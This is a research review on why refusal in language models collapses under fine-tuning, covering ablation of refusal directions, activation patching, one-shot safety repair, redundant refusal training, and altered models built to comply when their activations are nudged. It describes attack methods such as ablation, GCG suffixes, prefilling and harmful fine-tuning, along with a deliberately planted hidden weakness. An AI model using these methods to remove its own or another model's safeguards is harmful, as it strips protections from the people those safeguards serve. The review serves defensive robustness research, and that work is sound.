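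If a model has a single weight $z$ and refuses with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. The empirical Fisher information is $(1-p)^2$ when we always use a refusal as the answer.

| Stage | Probability of refusal | Fisher information | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra safety training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After it | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

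The empirical Fisher falls by a factor of 100 and then rises by a factor of 361. The true Fisher is the same at the start and end of that rise, so the empirical Fisher mostly reflects how badly the model predicts the refusal.

A similar effect could explain much of the flattening. Guo and colleagues took their 100 harmful prompts from the dataset they used for the extra safety training. After five passes over that data, the model would give GPT-4o's wording a high probability, which would shrink the gradients. The released model might refuse the same prompts in different words and still show large gradients.

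Poor fit explains the re-sharpening less completely. If the refusals had only become less likely, we would expect gradients to grow through much of the network, but they grew only near the output, so the last layers do seem to have changed in some way.

Even so, the re-sharpening can't explain why the first updates did so much damage. Guo and colleagues argue that high sharpness lets small updates disrupt refusal, but they measured the high sharpness after the updates. Fine-tuning began from the flattened model, which by that argument should have been hard to disrupt.

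ASAM and LoRA both reduced the damage from fine-tuning on 100 examples, which fits the sharpness account. But they also protected general knowledge, and LoRA, the more protective of the two, left the released Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged at 68.2%. Both methods may simply change the model less, so these results don't settle whether sharpness explains the damage.

### Compliance overtakes refusal

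Like Tan and colleagues, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations at each layer directly into scores for possible next words. For each harmful prompt, they calculated a margin by subtracting the highest score among words that typically open a compliant answer from the highest score among words that open a refusal. A positive margin means that the top refusal word scored higher.

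In the model with 10,000 safety examples, the refusal score rose through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose in the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, and the refusal score never exceeded it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal remained but the compliance signal became stronger.

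This fits the finding that probes can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after refusal is gone. But a rising refusal score is weak evidence by itself, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Running the same test on harmless prompts would help, because if the refusal score rises just as much when the prompt asks for a cake recipe, the increase is not a response to harm.

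### How early patching works

Guo and colleagues tested causation with activation patching. They copied the safe model's activation into the fine-tuned model at one layer, at the position where the answer begins, and measured how much of the lost refusal margin returned. Patching later layers restored more of the margin, and patching the final layer restored 96.9%. They take this as evidence that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

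The 96.9% figure can't support that conclusion. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into word scores. If those two steps were identical in both models, the patch would restore exactly 100%, wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Fine-tuning probably changed those steps slightly, which would explain the missing 3.1%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* treats the last-layer patch as a ceiling for judging patches at earlier layers, which is a better use of it.

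The earliest layer at which patching works is the informative figure. Guo and colleagues plot the effect by layer but don't discuss the values before the last one. In the harmfully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B of *Refusal Localizes*, patching already restored most refusals at layer 15 of 32. By layer 18 it restored refusal for 90% to 93% of harmful prompts, close to the ceiling of 92% to 96%. The 13 layers above layer 18 still had all their fine-tuned weights, so in that model the changes to those layers were not enough to stop refusal when the activations reaching them had been patched.

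The two experiments differ in ways that could affect their results. One used harmless data and trained all the weights, and the other used harmful data and LoRA. Guo and colleagues also patched a single position, while the other team patched every token of the prompt and answer. After a single-position patch in a middle layer, later layers can still use unpatched activations from the rest of the prompt. This would make patches in earlier layers look weaker, and the patching effect could rise gradually with depth even if the damage began in the middle layers.

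A second experiment in *Refusal Localizes* tests more directly whether the damage has to be near the output. The researchers fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples, updating either only the last four layers or only the first four. Llama Guard classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Refusals, last four trained | Unsafe answers, last four trained | Refusals, first four trained | Unsafe answers, first four trained |
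|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 70–75% | 0–3% | 90–94% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–1% | 3–28% | 0–4% | 77–95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10–16% | 4–12% | 5–14% | 50–84% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57–69% | 1–3% | 1–3% | 78–94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1–3% | 0–2% | 16–30% | 60–74% |

Training only the last four layers removed the usual refusal phrases from most models, but only Llama then gave mostly unsafe answers. Training only the first four layers made all five models unsafe. Fine-tuning can therefore break safety without changing the last layers, and in most of these models changing only those layers was not enough to make most answers unsafe. However, the study's default recipe trained only the attention matrices, and Guo and colleagues found the re-sharpening in an MLP matrix, so training the late MLPs might do more harm.

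The location of the damage also depends on which layers the attacker can change. When the team froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama and trained the rest, refusal still disappeared, but patching had to reach layer 27 or 28 before it worked. Fine-tuning can evidently break refusal through the later layers when it can't change the earlier ones. A stronger test of the output-routing account would be to patch all token positions in the models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data.

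### Restoring refusal with a few examples

Lost refusals are easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that after an attack with 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0%. After an attack with 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The repair mostly preserved general ability, but in the fully fine-tuned models, training on 10,000 safety examples lowered scores on a yes/no reading test by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen.

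In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. They trained on it for ten passes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
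| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dialogue summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, also fell from 12.4% back to 0%. Performance on the fine-tuning tasks hardly changed, so the repaired models were not refusing everything. They may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous more often.

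The choice of example mattered. In a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on harmful data, general refusals brought the success rate down to between 0% and 0.3%, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the similarity of safety gradients, which means that one example pushes the weights in much the same directions as hundreds would. In four models, the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those from a batch of refusals (1 is complete overlap).

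Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without training by starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for Llama with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have it. That is plausible, but almost any language model will tend to follow an apology with a refusal because other continuations would read oddly.

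Quick recovery suggests that the fine-tuned model can still tell which requests are harmful. It is weaker evidence that the original refusal mechanism survives, because the model could be learning a new link between harmfulness and refusal. Pretrained models also separate harmful from harmless prompts well, so they might learn to refuse from ten examples too. Comparing how fast pretrained and fine-tuned models learn to refuse would show how much of the original safety training remains.

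Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, similarly infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weight space without erasing it. They studied the loss landscape, which describes how a model's prediction error changes as its weights change. In Llama-3 8B, the curvature of this landscape differed before and after fine-tuning by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data.

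This result may have little to do with refusal. The formula Bach and colleagues used measures how well the model predicts the input text, and their harmful dataset is a list of instructions. A stable landscape could mean only that the model still predicts the wording of those instructions about as well as before. That would explain why they found almost no change, while Guo and colleagues, who scored refusals, found an 11-fold change.

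### Three conditions and a fourth-power law

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that unrelated fine-tuning can damage safety because training follows a curved path. The path can start out avoiding the directions in the model's weights that safety depends on, then bend towards them. A random update would almost never damage safety. If safety depended on 20 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, only about 20/8,000,000,000 of the update's squared length would lie in those directions.

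Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The Fisher information for a safety behaviour is concentrated in a few directions, and the eigenvalues there are large.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient, $g$, lies almost entirely outside those directions, with a component of at most a small number $\varepsilon$ inside them.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least $\gamma$, weighted by how sensitive they are.

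If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights after a short training time $t$ have moved by approximately

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}Hg$$

The first term barely touches the sensitive directions. The second moves the model into them by at least $\gamma t^2/2$. Since the loss of safety is about half the square of that weighted movement, it should grow as

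$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\tfrac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. A safety check early in training could show almost no damage shortly before a steep decline.

The published proof does not quite establish this law. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term proportional to $t^3$. At short times, where the approximation is supposed to hold, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the bound can be negative. If the first gradient had no effect at all on refusals, the cubic term would disappear, leaving a fourth-power term that might not have the predicted size. The proof allows a small effect, so it needs a further assumption to establish the law.

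The experiments test parts of the theory but not its fourth-power claim. Springer and colleagues confirmed that the Fisher information for 100 safe answers is concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model grade their answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
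|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| School mathematics, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected risky examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
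| Harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama ended slightly below the starting score.

The Overlap Score for each run is $\Delta W^\top F\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights. When all weights were trainable, the score was generally higher for the more damaging datasets. But the selected Alpaca examples made Llama much more harmful and still scored about as low as the benign data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so it would be useful to know how well size alone predicts the damage.

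### Sharp or flat

The two accounts seem to conflict about what alignment does to the weights. Springer and colleagues describe an aligned model as sharply curved along a few directions, and therefore brittle, but Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training makes a model about 100 times flatter.

Distinguishing concentration from size resolves part of the conflict. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 put 98% of the total in one direction, and so do eigenvalues a hundred times smaller. Springer and colleagues measured how concentrated the spectrum was in already-aligned models. They did not compare its size before and after alignment, so their data don't contradict the flattening.

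The theory still has trouble explaining the flattened Llama's result. It predicts damage proportional to the Fisher information along the fine-tuning path, so a model 100 times flatter should lose about a hundredth as much safety from the same weight changes. After 100 harmless examples, the flattened Llama's compliance rate on harmful requests was 59.6%, against 75.4% for the released model, which is a much smaller difference than predicted. The two models may have followed different paths during fine-tuning, and compliance need not rise in proportion to the safety loss the theory predicts.

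More simply, the true curvature may have fallen much less than the measurements suggest. Springer and colleagues also calculated gradients on fixed answers, so neither study establishes how sharp an aligned model is. Sampling answers from the model before taking gradients would be a better test.

### What developers could measure beforehand

A developer could calculate the concentration and sharpness measures from *When Safety Routing Breaks* before fine-tuning, but measuring re-sharpening requires the fine-tuned model. The concentration figures come from one model, so they can't show whether models with more concentrated safety break sooner. Sharpness has been a worse predictor so far, since the flattened models still broke within 25 updates.

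Springer and colleagues propose estimating the coupling $\gamma$ before training. $\gamma$ has an advantage over scores based only on the aligned model because it also depends on the fine-tuning data. They did not calculate it, saying that it would take too much computation. Their Overlap Score can't be used as a forecast because it requires the weight changes from a finished fine-tuning run.

Estimating $\gamma$ may take less computation than Springer and colleagues suggest. The full matrix $H$ is too large to compute, but the theory uses only its product with one vector, $Hg$. A developer can approximate that product by taking a tiny step along $g$ and measuring how the gradient changes, then project the result onto the sensitive directions, which Springer and colleagues already estimate. The selected Alpaca examples would make a good first test, since the Overlap Score did not identify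 them even when computed with the finished weights.

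## Whether refusal spread over more dimensions is sturdier

If refusal is fragile because it depends on only a few directions, training a model to refuse through more of them might make refusal sturdier. Researchers have built models in roughly this way, and these models resist ablation much better than ordinary ones, but it is still unknown whether they also resist fine-tuning.

### Concept cones

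In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues search for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of using the difference in means. They start from a random vector and adjust it until it meets three requirements as well as possible:

- With the direction removed, the model answers harmful requests.
- With the direction added, the model refuses harmless requests.
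- With the direction removed, the model's answers to harmless requests stay the same.

In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating these directions broke refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and with fewer side effects. Ablating them lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 4.4 points, compared with 8.3 for the difference in means.

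The team then optimised several perpendicular vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ together and required every positive mixture of them to control refusal too:

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

These mixtures form a cone. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The team drew 256 random directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time, and found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

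When a model has a cone of refusal directions, removing almost any one of them makes it comply, so a larger cone gives an attacker more options. The directions don't back each other up, since the remaining ones fail to trigger refusal.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. In Gemma-2-2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in the later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

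They found several such directions, though each new one tended to break fewer refusals than the last. Removing more of them together from Gemma-2-2B broke more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. This suggests some redundancy, since refusals that survived the removal of one direction often failed once the next was removed too. But the redundancy offers little protection, because removing a single well-chosen direction can still disable most refusals.

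These experiments mainly tested ablation and steering. In one jailbreak test, 36% of attacks succeeded using meaningless suffixes optimised to suppress one of the independent directions. RefusalGuard later tracked how a similar subspace drifted during fine-tuning, but did not compare models with subspaces of different sizes.

### Stable rank and the first word of a refusal

Counting directions says little about concentration if one of them carries nearly all the signal. Stable rank takes their strength into account. Subtract the mean harmless activation from the activation for each harmful prompt, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how strongly the rows extend along each of its main directions, and the stable rank is

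$$\text{sr}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared value gives 102/100, or 1.02, for singular values of 10, 1 and 1, and 86/36, or 2.39, for values of 6, 5 and 5. Both matrices have three directions, but the first is nearly one-dimensional.

Refusal spread over more dimensions could be harder to remove by ablating a single direction. If every harmful prompt shifts the activation by (3, 3), the stable rank is 1, and ablating the mean direction removes the whole shift. If instead half the prompts shift it by (3, 0) and half by (0, 3), the stable rank is 2. The mean direction is still the diagonal, but ablating it leaves (1.5, −1.5) for the first half and (−1.5, 1.5) for the second, which later layers may still be able to use.

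In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, published in August 2026, Andrey Labunets traces low stable rank to the way refusals begin. When a model trains on a refusal whose first token is $r$, the gradient of the error with respect to the final activation is

$$g=-w_r+\sum_k p_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector the model uses to score token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. Training moves the activation against the gradient, towards $w_r$. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pulls the activation towards the same vector, whereas varied openings pull it in different directions.

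The stable rank of the first tokens themselves is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common. Even with sixteen different openings, it is only 2 if half of the refusals start with "I".

This derivation covers only the first token and supervised training. To test it on a real model, Labunets took one tiny training step for each of 60 prompts in OLMo-2-1B and measured how the activation moved. He repeated this for seven prompt sets. The stable rank of the movements was close to that of the refusal activations, with both around 1 to 3. The directions matched less well, with an average cosine of 0.56 between the main direction of movement and the refusal direction at the middle layer he used for ablation.

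He then tested whether ablation works less well when refusals are more varied. First, he assembled nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, each with refusals from the source dataset. The number of different tokens that began these refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. Sets with more opening tokens had a higher stable rank, and ablation increased harmful answers to them less. But he used the same model for all nine sets, and its own refusals began in far fewer ways than those in the dataset, so the results may simply reflect more varied prompts.

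In the second test, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings, and compared them at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings again had a higher stable rank and were less affected by ablation. In the two runs he followed over time, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and at most 37.5 points with 16.

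I think this result is promising, but the experiment was very small. Out of 40 questions, those drops amount to 22 and 15 refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of ablation also peaked soon after the model learned to refuse and then faded, so the comparison depends on when the effect is measured.

Another of his results suggests that stable rank is only part of the explanation. Ablation worked less well on the version of OLMo released after supervised training than on the later versions, although their stable ranks were about the same. Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence. He tested them only against the removal of a single direction, which he calculated from the same prompts he used for the attack. His experiment used fine-tuning to teach refusals, so it does not show how well those refusals survive later training.

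### Training refusal to work without its old directions

Coalson and Hong build redundancy more directly. Their method repeats three steps, normally ten times:

1. Use the gradient search from the work on cones to find a direction whose removal disables refusal.
2. Add it to a list, and remove every direction on the list from the activations at all layers and tokens.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with those directions missing, while keeping its original behaviour on 4,700 harmless prompts with nothing removed.

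The removal in the second step extends ordinary ablation to several directions:

$$h'=h-QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. The model can't use any of these directions during training, so it has to learn another way to refuse.

The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after this training. The second column averages six kinds of jailbreak, and the last two columns show the results after Coalson and Hong ablated a newly calculated direction.

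| Model | Jailbreaks | Difference in means ablated | Gradient-found direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 66.5% → 1.5% | 63.5% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 92.0% → 0% | 93.0% → 17.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 91.0% → 0% | 93.0% → 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 60.0% → 0% | 44.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

The models stayed useful, though some refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous. Compliance with these questions fell from 72% to 46% for Llama-2-7B and from 100% to 76% for Gemma-2-9B.

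A control experiment suggests that the redundancy itself helps. Coalson and Hong trained other copies the same way but removed only the newest direction each time, so the models could keep relying on earlier ones. When they removed all ten directions from Llama-3-8B, harmful answers rose to 97% in the control but to 1% in the redundant model. In Gemma-2-2B, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often against the control as against the redundant model.

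The 1% figure is low partly because the model was trained to refuse with those directions removed. The 17% in the table comes from a stricter test, which used a direction calculated after training. Ten rounds also did not clearly produce ten directions that work for refusal. In Llama-3-8B, only the first five were noticeably active on harmful prompts. Jailbreaks weakened those five by 10% to 58%, but no jailbreak suppressed all of them.

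A model can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to ablation. Latent adversarial training, a rival method that teaches a model to refuse while an optimiser disturbs its activations, allowed 2.1% of jailbreaks on average, against 1.6% for the redundant models, a gap that is not statistically significant. But after the difference in means was ablated, the Llama-3-8B trained with the rival method gave harmful answers to 51.5% of prompts, while the redundant Llama-3-8B gave none.

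The redundant Llama-3-8B is highly vulnerable to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. Across the five models, the new training cut the success rate of this attack from 49.6% to 21.7%. But it still worked on Llama-3-8B at least 83.5% of the time, even though that model had the lowest jailbreak rate of the five.

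This could matter for fine-tuning, which Guo and colleagues found can also make a model start complying. Extra directions that trigger refusal at the start of an answer may not help the model stop once it has begun to comply.

Coalson and Hong also disabled neurons that matter for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. In three of the four original models they tested, they could raise the rate of harmful answers to at least 85% with less than an 8% loss of general accuracy. In the redundant models, the rate did not pass 85% until the loss reached about 19%. This is mildly encouraging because disabling neurons is closer to changing the weights than ablation is, but they report no fine-tuning attack.

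### Making safety less linear

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, take almost the opposite approach, arguing that wide activations let a model represent safety along a straight line, which makes the model easy to steer. Their evidence on width comes from emotion rather than safety, because the smaller models had no safety-trained versions. Probes distinguished positive from negative situations more accurately in models with more than about 2,000 activation dimensions, but those models were also larger and generally more capable.

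Two methods are meant to make safety less linear. Both force some of the model's information through fewer dimensions and then train the model to refuse. One applies a random projection inside one attention head per layer. The other inserts a bottleneck after the first layer. In Llama-2-7B, this bottleneck compresses 4,096 dimensions to 2,048 and expands them again. The table shows refusals of harmful prompts after ablation, and accuracy on school math problems without any attack.

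| Model | Measure | Original | Refusal training only | Random projection | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals after ablation | 7% | 47% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 24.3% | 22.1% | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Refusals after ablation | 14% | 64% | 98% | 78% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Mathematics | 50.6% | 39.8% | 14.8% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Refusals after ablation | 0% | 48% | 98% | 65% |
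| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics | 82.0% | 81.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement. The projection adds more but severely reduces mathematical ability. The bottleneck in Llama-2-7B is the most convincing case because it restored nearly all refusals with little loss of ability.

A model can become almost immune to ablation without becoming harder to jailbreak. Teo and colleagues also attacked the Llama-2 models with GCG, an automated search for suffixes that make a model comply. The attack succeeded 42% of the time against the original, 43% against the bottleneck version and 53% against the projected one.

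Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts less accurately in the altered models, most clearly in Llama and Gemma. The altered models therefore had lower separation but resisted ablation better, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple safety-margin account. Teo and colleagues do not report testing whether the altered models withstand fine-tuning.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

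Spreading refusal over several directions may help less if those directions also serve other purposes. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) that no linear subspace of the weights or activations serves only safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and, unlike the other teams in this section, measured the effects of harmful fine-tuning.

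The researchers first found the main directions of the weight change between each pretrained model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. Finally, they kept only the part of the new weight change that lay within the main alignment directions, or only the part outside them. If those directions were specific to safety, this filtering should have changed harmfulness and left mathematics performance unchanged.

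Mathematics accuracy and harmfulness generally rose and fell together. In the smallest Qwen model, the mixed data raised accuracy from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a five-point scale. When the researchers kept only the part of the change within the top half of the alignment directions, the model scored 55% and 1.80. Keeping a random half gave 52% and 1.68. The top alignment directions therefore influenced both good and bad behaviour more than the random half did.

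The largest Qwen model fits this account less well. It scored 75% in mathematics with both the alignment directions and the random ones, but its harmfulness was 1.60 with the alignment directions and 1.48 with the random ones. This small difference is weak evidence that the alignment directions matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training. The changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those from fine-tuning on mathematics than with those from alignment, even though harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment's effects.

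Their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable in activations is harder to accept. They based it on finding that harmful prompts and mathematics problems produce activations with overlapping main directions, sometimes more so than two sets of harmful prompts do. But two groups can share their main directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones have (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both groups vary only along the first axis, yet the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. So probes can score above 0.9 even when the subspaces overlap.

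The results on weights matter more for redundancy. Suppose a model has five routes to refusal and fine-tuning has a 50% chance of breaking each. If the routes fail independently, all five fail about 3% of the time. If they depend on the same weights and fail together, all five fail 50% of the time, the same as for a single route. Coalson and Hong showed that their directions can compensate for each other when someone removes them from the activations, but this does not establish that they would fail independently during fine-tuning.

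### From ablation to fine-tuning

None of these studies reports a comparison of how long safety lasts under fine-tuning in models whose refusals use different numbers of directions. The nearest evidence is that Gemma's refusals were the easiest to remove in Nakamura's ablations but not the first to disappear in Lee and colleagues' LoRA test.

It is reasonable to expect redundancy to help, since fine-tuning would have to disable more routes before the model complied. But fine-tuning is more adaptable than ablation, which removes directions that someone chose in advance. When the training data contain answers to harmful requests, each step changes whatever still makes those answers unlikely, including any backup route that has started to matter. Redundancy might protect better against fine-tuning on harmless data, which does not target refusals in this way.

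Comparing Coalson and Hong's redundant models with their control models would be a good test of whether redundancy slows the loss of refusal. The control models received the same prompts and the same kind of training, but did not learn to refuse with all the earlier directions missing. The test would fine-tune both kinds of model on the same small sets of harmful and harmless examples and count how many examples each can withstand.

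## Models with the same separation and different resistance to fine-tuning

Separation alone does not determine how long refusals last under fine-tuning. In June 2026, researchers built pairs of models with the same separation score on a probe, but harmful fine-tuning made one model in each pair lose its refusals up to five times as fast as the other.

One model in each pair was an ordinary aligned model, either Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. The other was a copy that the team had trained to keep refusing in normal use but to comply if someone shifted its activations slightly at one middle layer. The altered models therefore behave like the originals, but a much smaller change to their activations makes them behave harmfully. For comparison, the team also made an openly harmful version of each model.

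### Observing a model

The team distinguishes observing a model from disturbing it. Observing means running the model unchanged and examining its answers or activations. Disturbing it means changing its activations or weights, or searching for inputs that make it fail.

The original and altered models differed little in their answers. Given 60 direct harmful requests, Gemma complied with 0% both before and after the alteration, Llama with 2% before and 0% after, and Qwen with 13% before and 5% after. All six models answered at least 96% of ordinary questions.

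A set of 15 simple jailbreaks gave mixed results. Five worked on the altered Llama but not on the original, while the altered Gemma had one fewer success than its original and the altered Qwen had one more. The team attributes these differences to chance, which is less convincing for Llama, where the p-value is 0.06 and a sixth such jailbreak would have lowered it to 0.03. When the team later attacked both Llama models with GCG, the automated suffix search, it succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the altered model and 16% against the original. A larger set of jailbreaks might have revealed the altered Llama's weakness without any changes to its activations.

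The team then trained a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to that model's altered copy. The AUROC was at least 0.9999 for all six models. The threshold had not shifted either, since the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes changed by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the probe measured

This probe separates refusals from compliant answers to the same harmful prompts, rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones. It uses activations averaged over the answer. Refusals and compliant answers differ in nearly every word, so the probe may have learned little beyond the wording, a problem that also affects probes on prompts. The score is also too close to 1 to show small differences between models.

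The altered models did look different at the last token of the prompt. On a line from the original model's average activation (0) to the openly harmful model's (1), the altered models averaged 0.98 to 0.99 at the altered layer across 24 harmful requests. By the output layer, their averages had fallen to 0.10 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen, and the models refused the requests.

These activations also affect behaviour. When the team copied them from the altered models into the originals, the originals' compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 17% for Gemma, from 2% to 55% for Llama and from 13% to 43% for Qwen.

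The difference was therefore present in the undisturbed activations, but the probe used activations from other tokens. The team points out that an ordinary auditor could not draw the line from 0 to 1, because that requires an openly harmful version of the model. An auditor could still calculate Cohen's d between harmful and harmless prompts at the last token, but the team does not report this for the altered models. The Geometric Fragility Score also uses last-token activations and might have distinguished the two versions.

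The experiment therefore shows that models with equally separable answers can differ greatly in fragility. It leaves open whether the same is true of models with equally separable prompts, and most forecasts use the separation between prompts.

### Counting the steps to collapse

To measure fragility, the team fine-tuned all the weights of each model on harmful examples and tested it every five steps on 60 requests. They recorded the first test at which a classifier judged at least 80% of the answers harmful. Models can be ranked by how soon they reach this threshold even if they all end up complying, as nearly all did in the LoRA test of the Geometric Fragility Score. Here too, the share of harmful answers leveled off above 80% for both versions of every model.

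The team used two datasets. One had different examples from the same collection as the data used to make the altered models, and the other was unrelated. The table gives the average onset over three runs.

| Model | Related data, original | Related data, altered | Unrelated data, original | Unrelated data, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 steps | 5.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
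| Qwen 2.5 3B | 25.0 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 5.0 |

The altered models collapsed sooner even though they complied with fewer requests than the originals before fine-tuning. Some may have collapsed even sooner than the table shows, because the first test during fine-tuning was at step 5. With the first dataset, the altered models might simply have relearned familiar material. Their disadvantage was smaller on the second, unrelated dataset, but it did not disappear.

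The altered models had already learned to give harmful answers when someone shifts their activations, so they may also have collapsed quickly because later fine-tuning needed to change less. Without a control model that had the same exposure to harmful answers but no hidden weakness, we can't tell how much of the speed comes from that earlier training and how much from where the activations lie.

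Onset also depends on the fine-tuning recipe. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. They note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred. In one of their tests, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 (on a scale from 0 to 1). After a strong attack, the score was at least 0.82 whether or not the defence was tuned. Comparing the original and altered models in each pair is still fair, because both received the same training.

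### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Disturbing a model's activations can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in measurements of separation. Suppose two models both place harmful and harmless prompts 3 standard deviations apart along one axis. The first complies with harmful prompts only if its activations move by 1.5 along that axis. The second also complies if they move by 0.2 at right angles to it. Cohen's d along the axis is 3 for both models, but the second is much easier to break.

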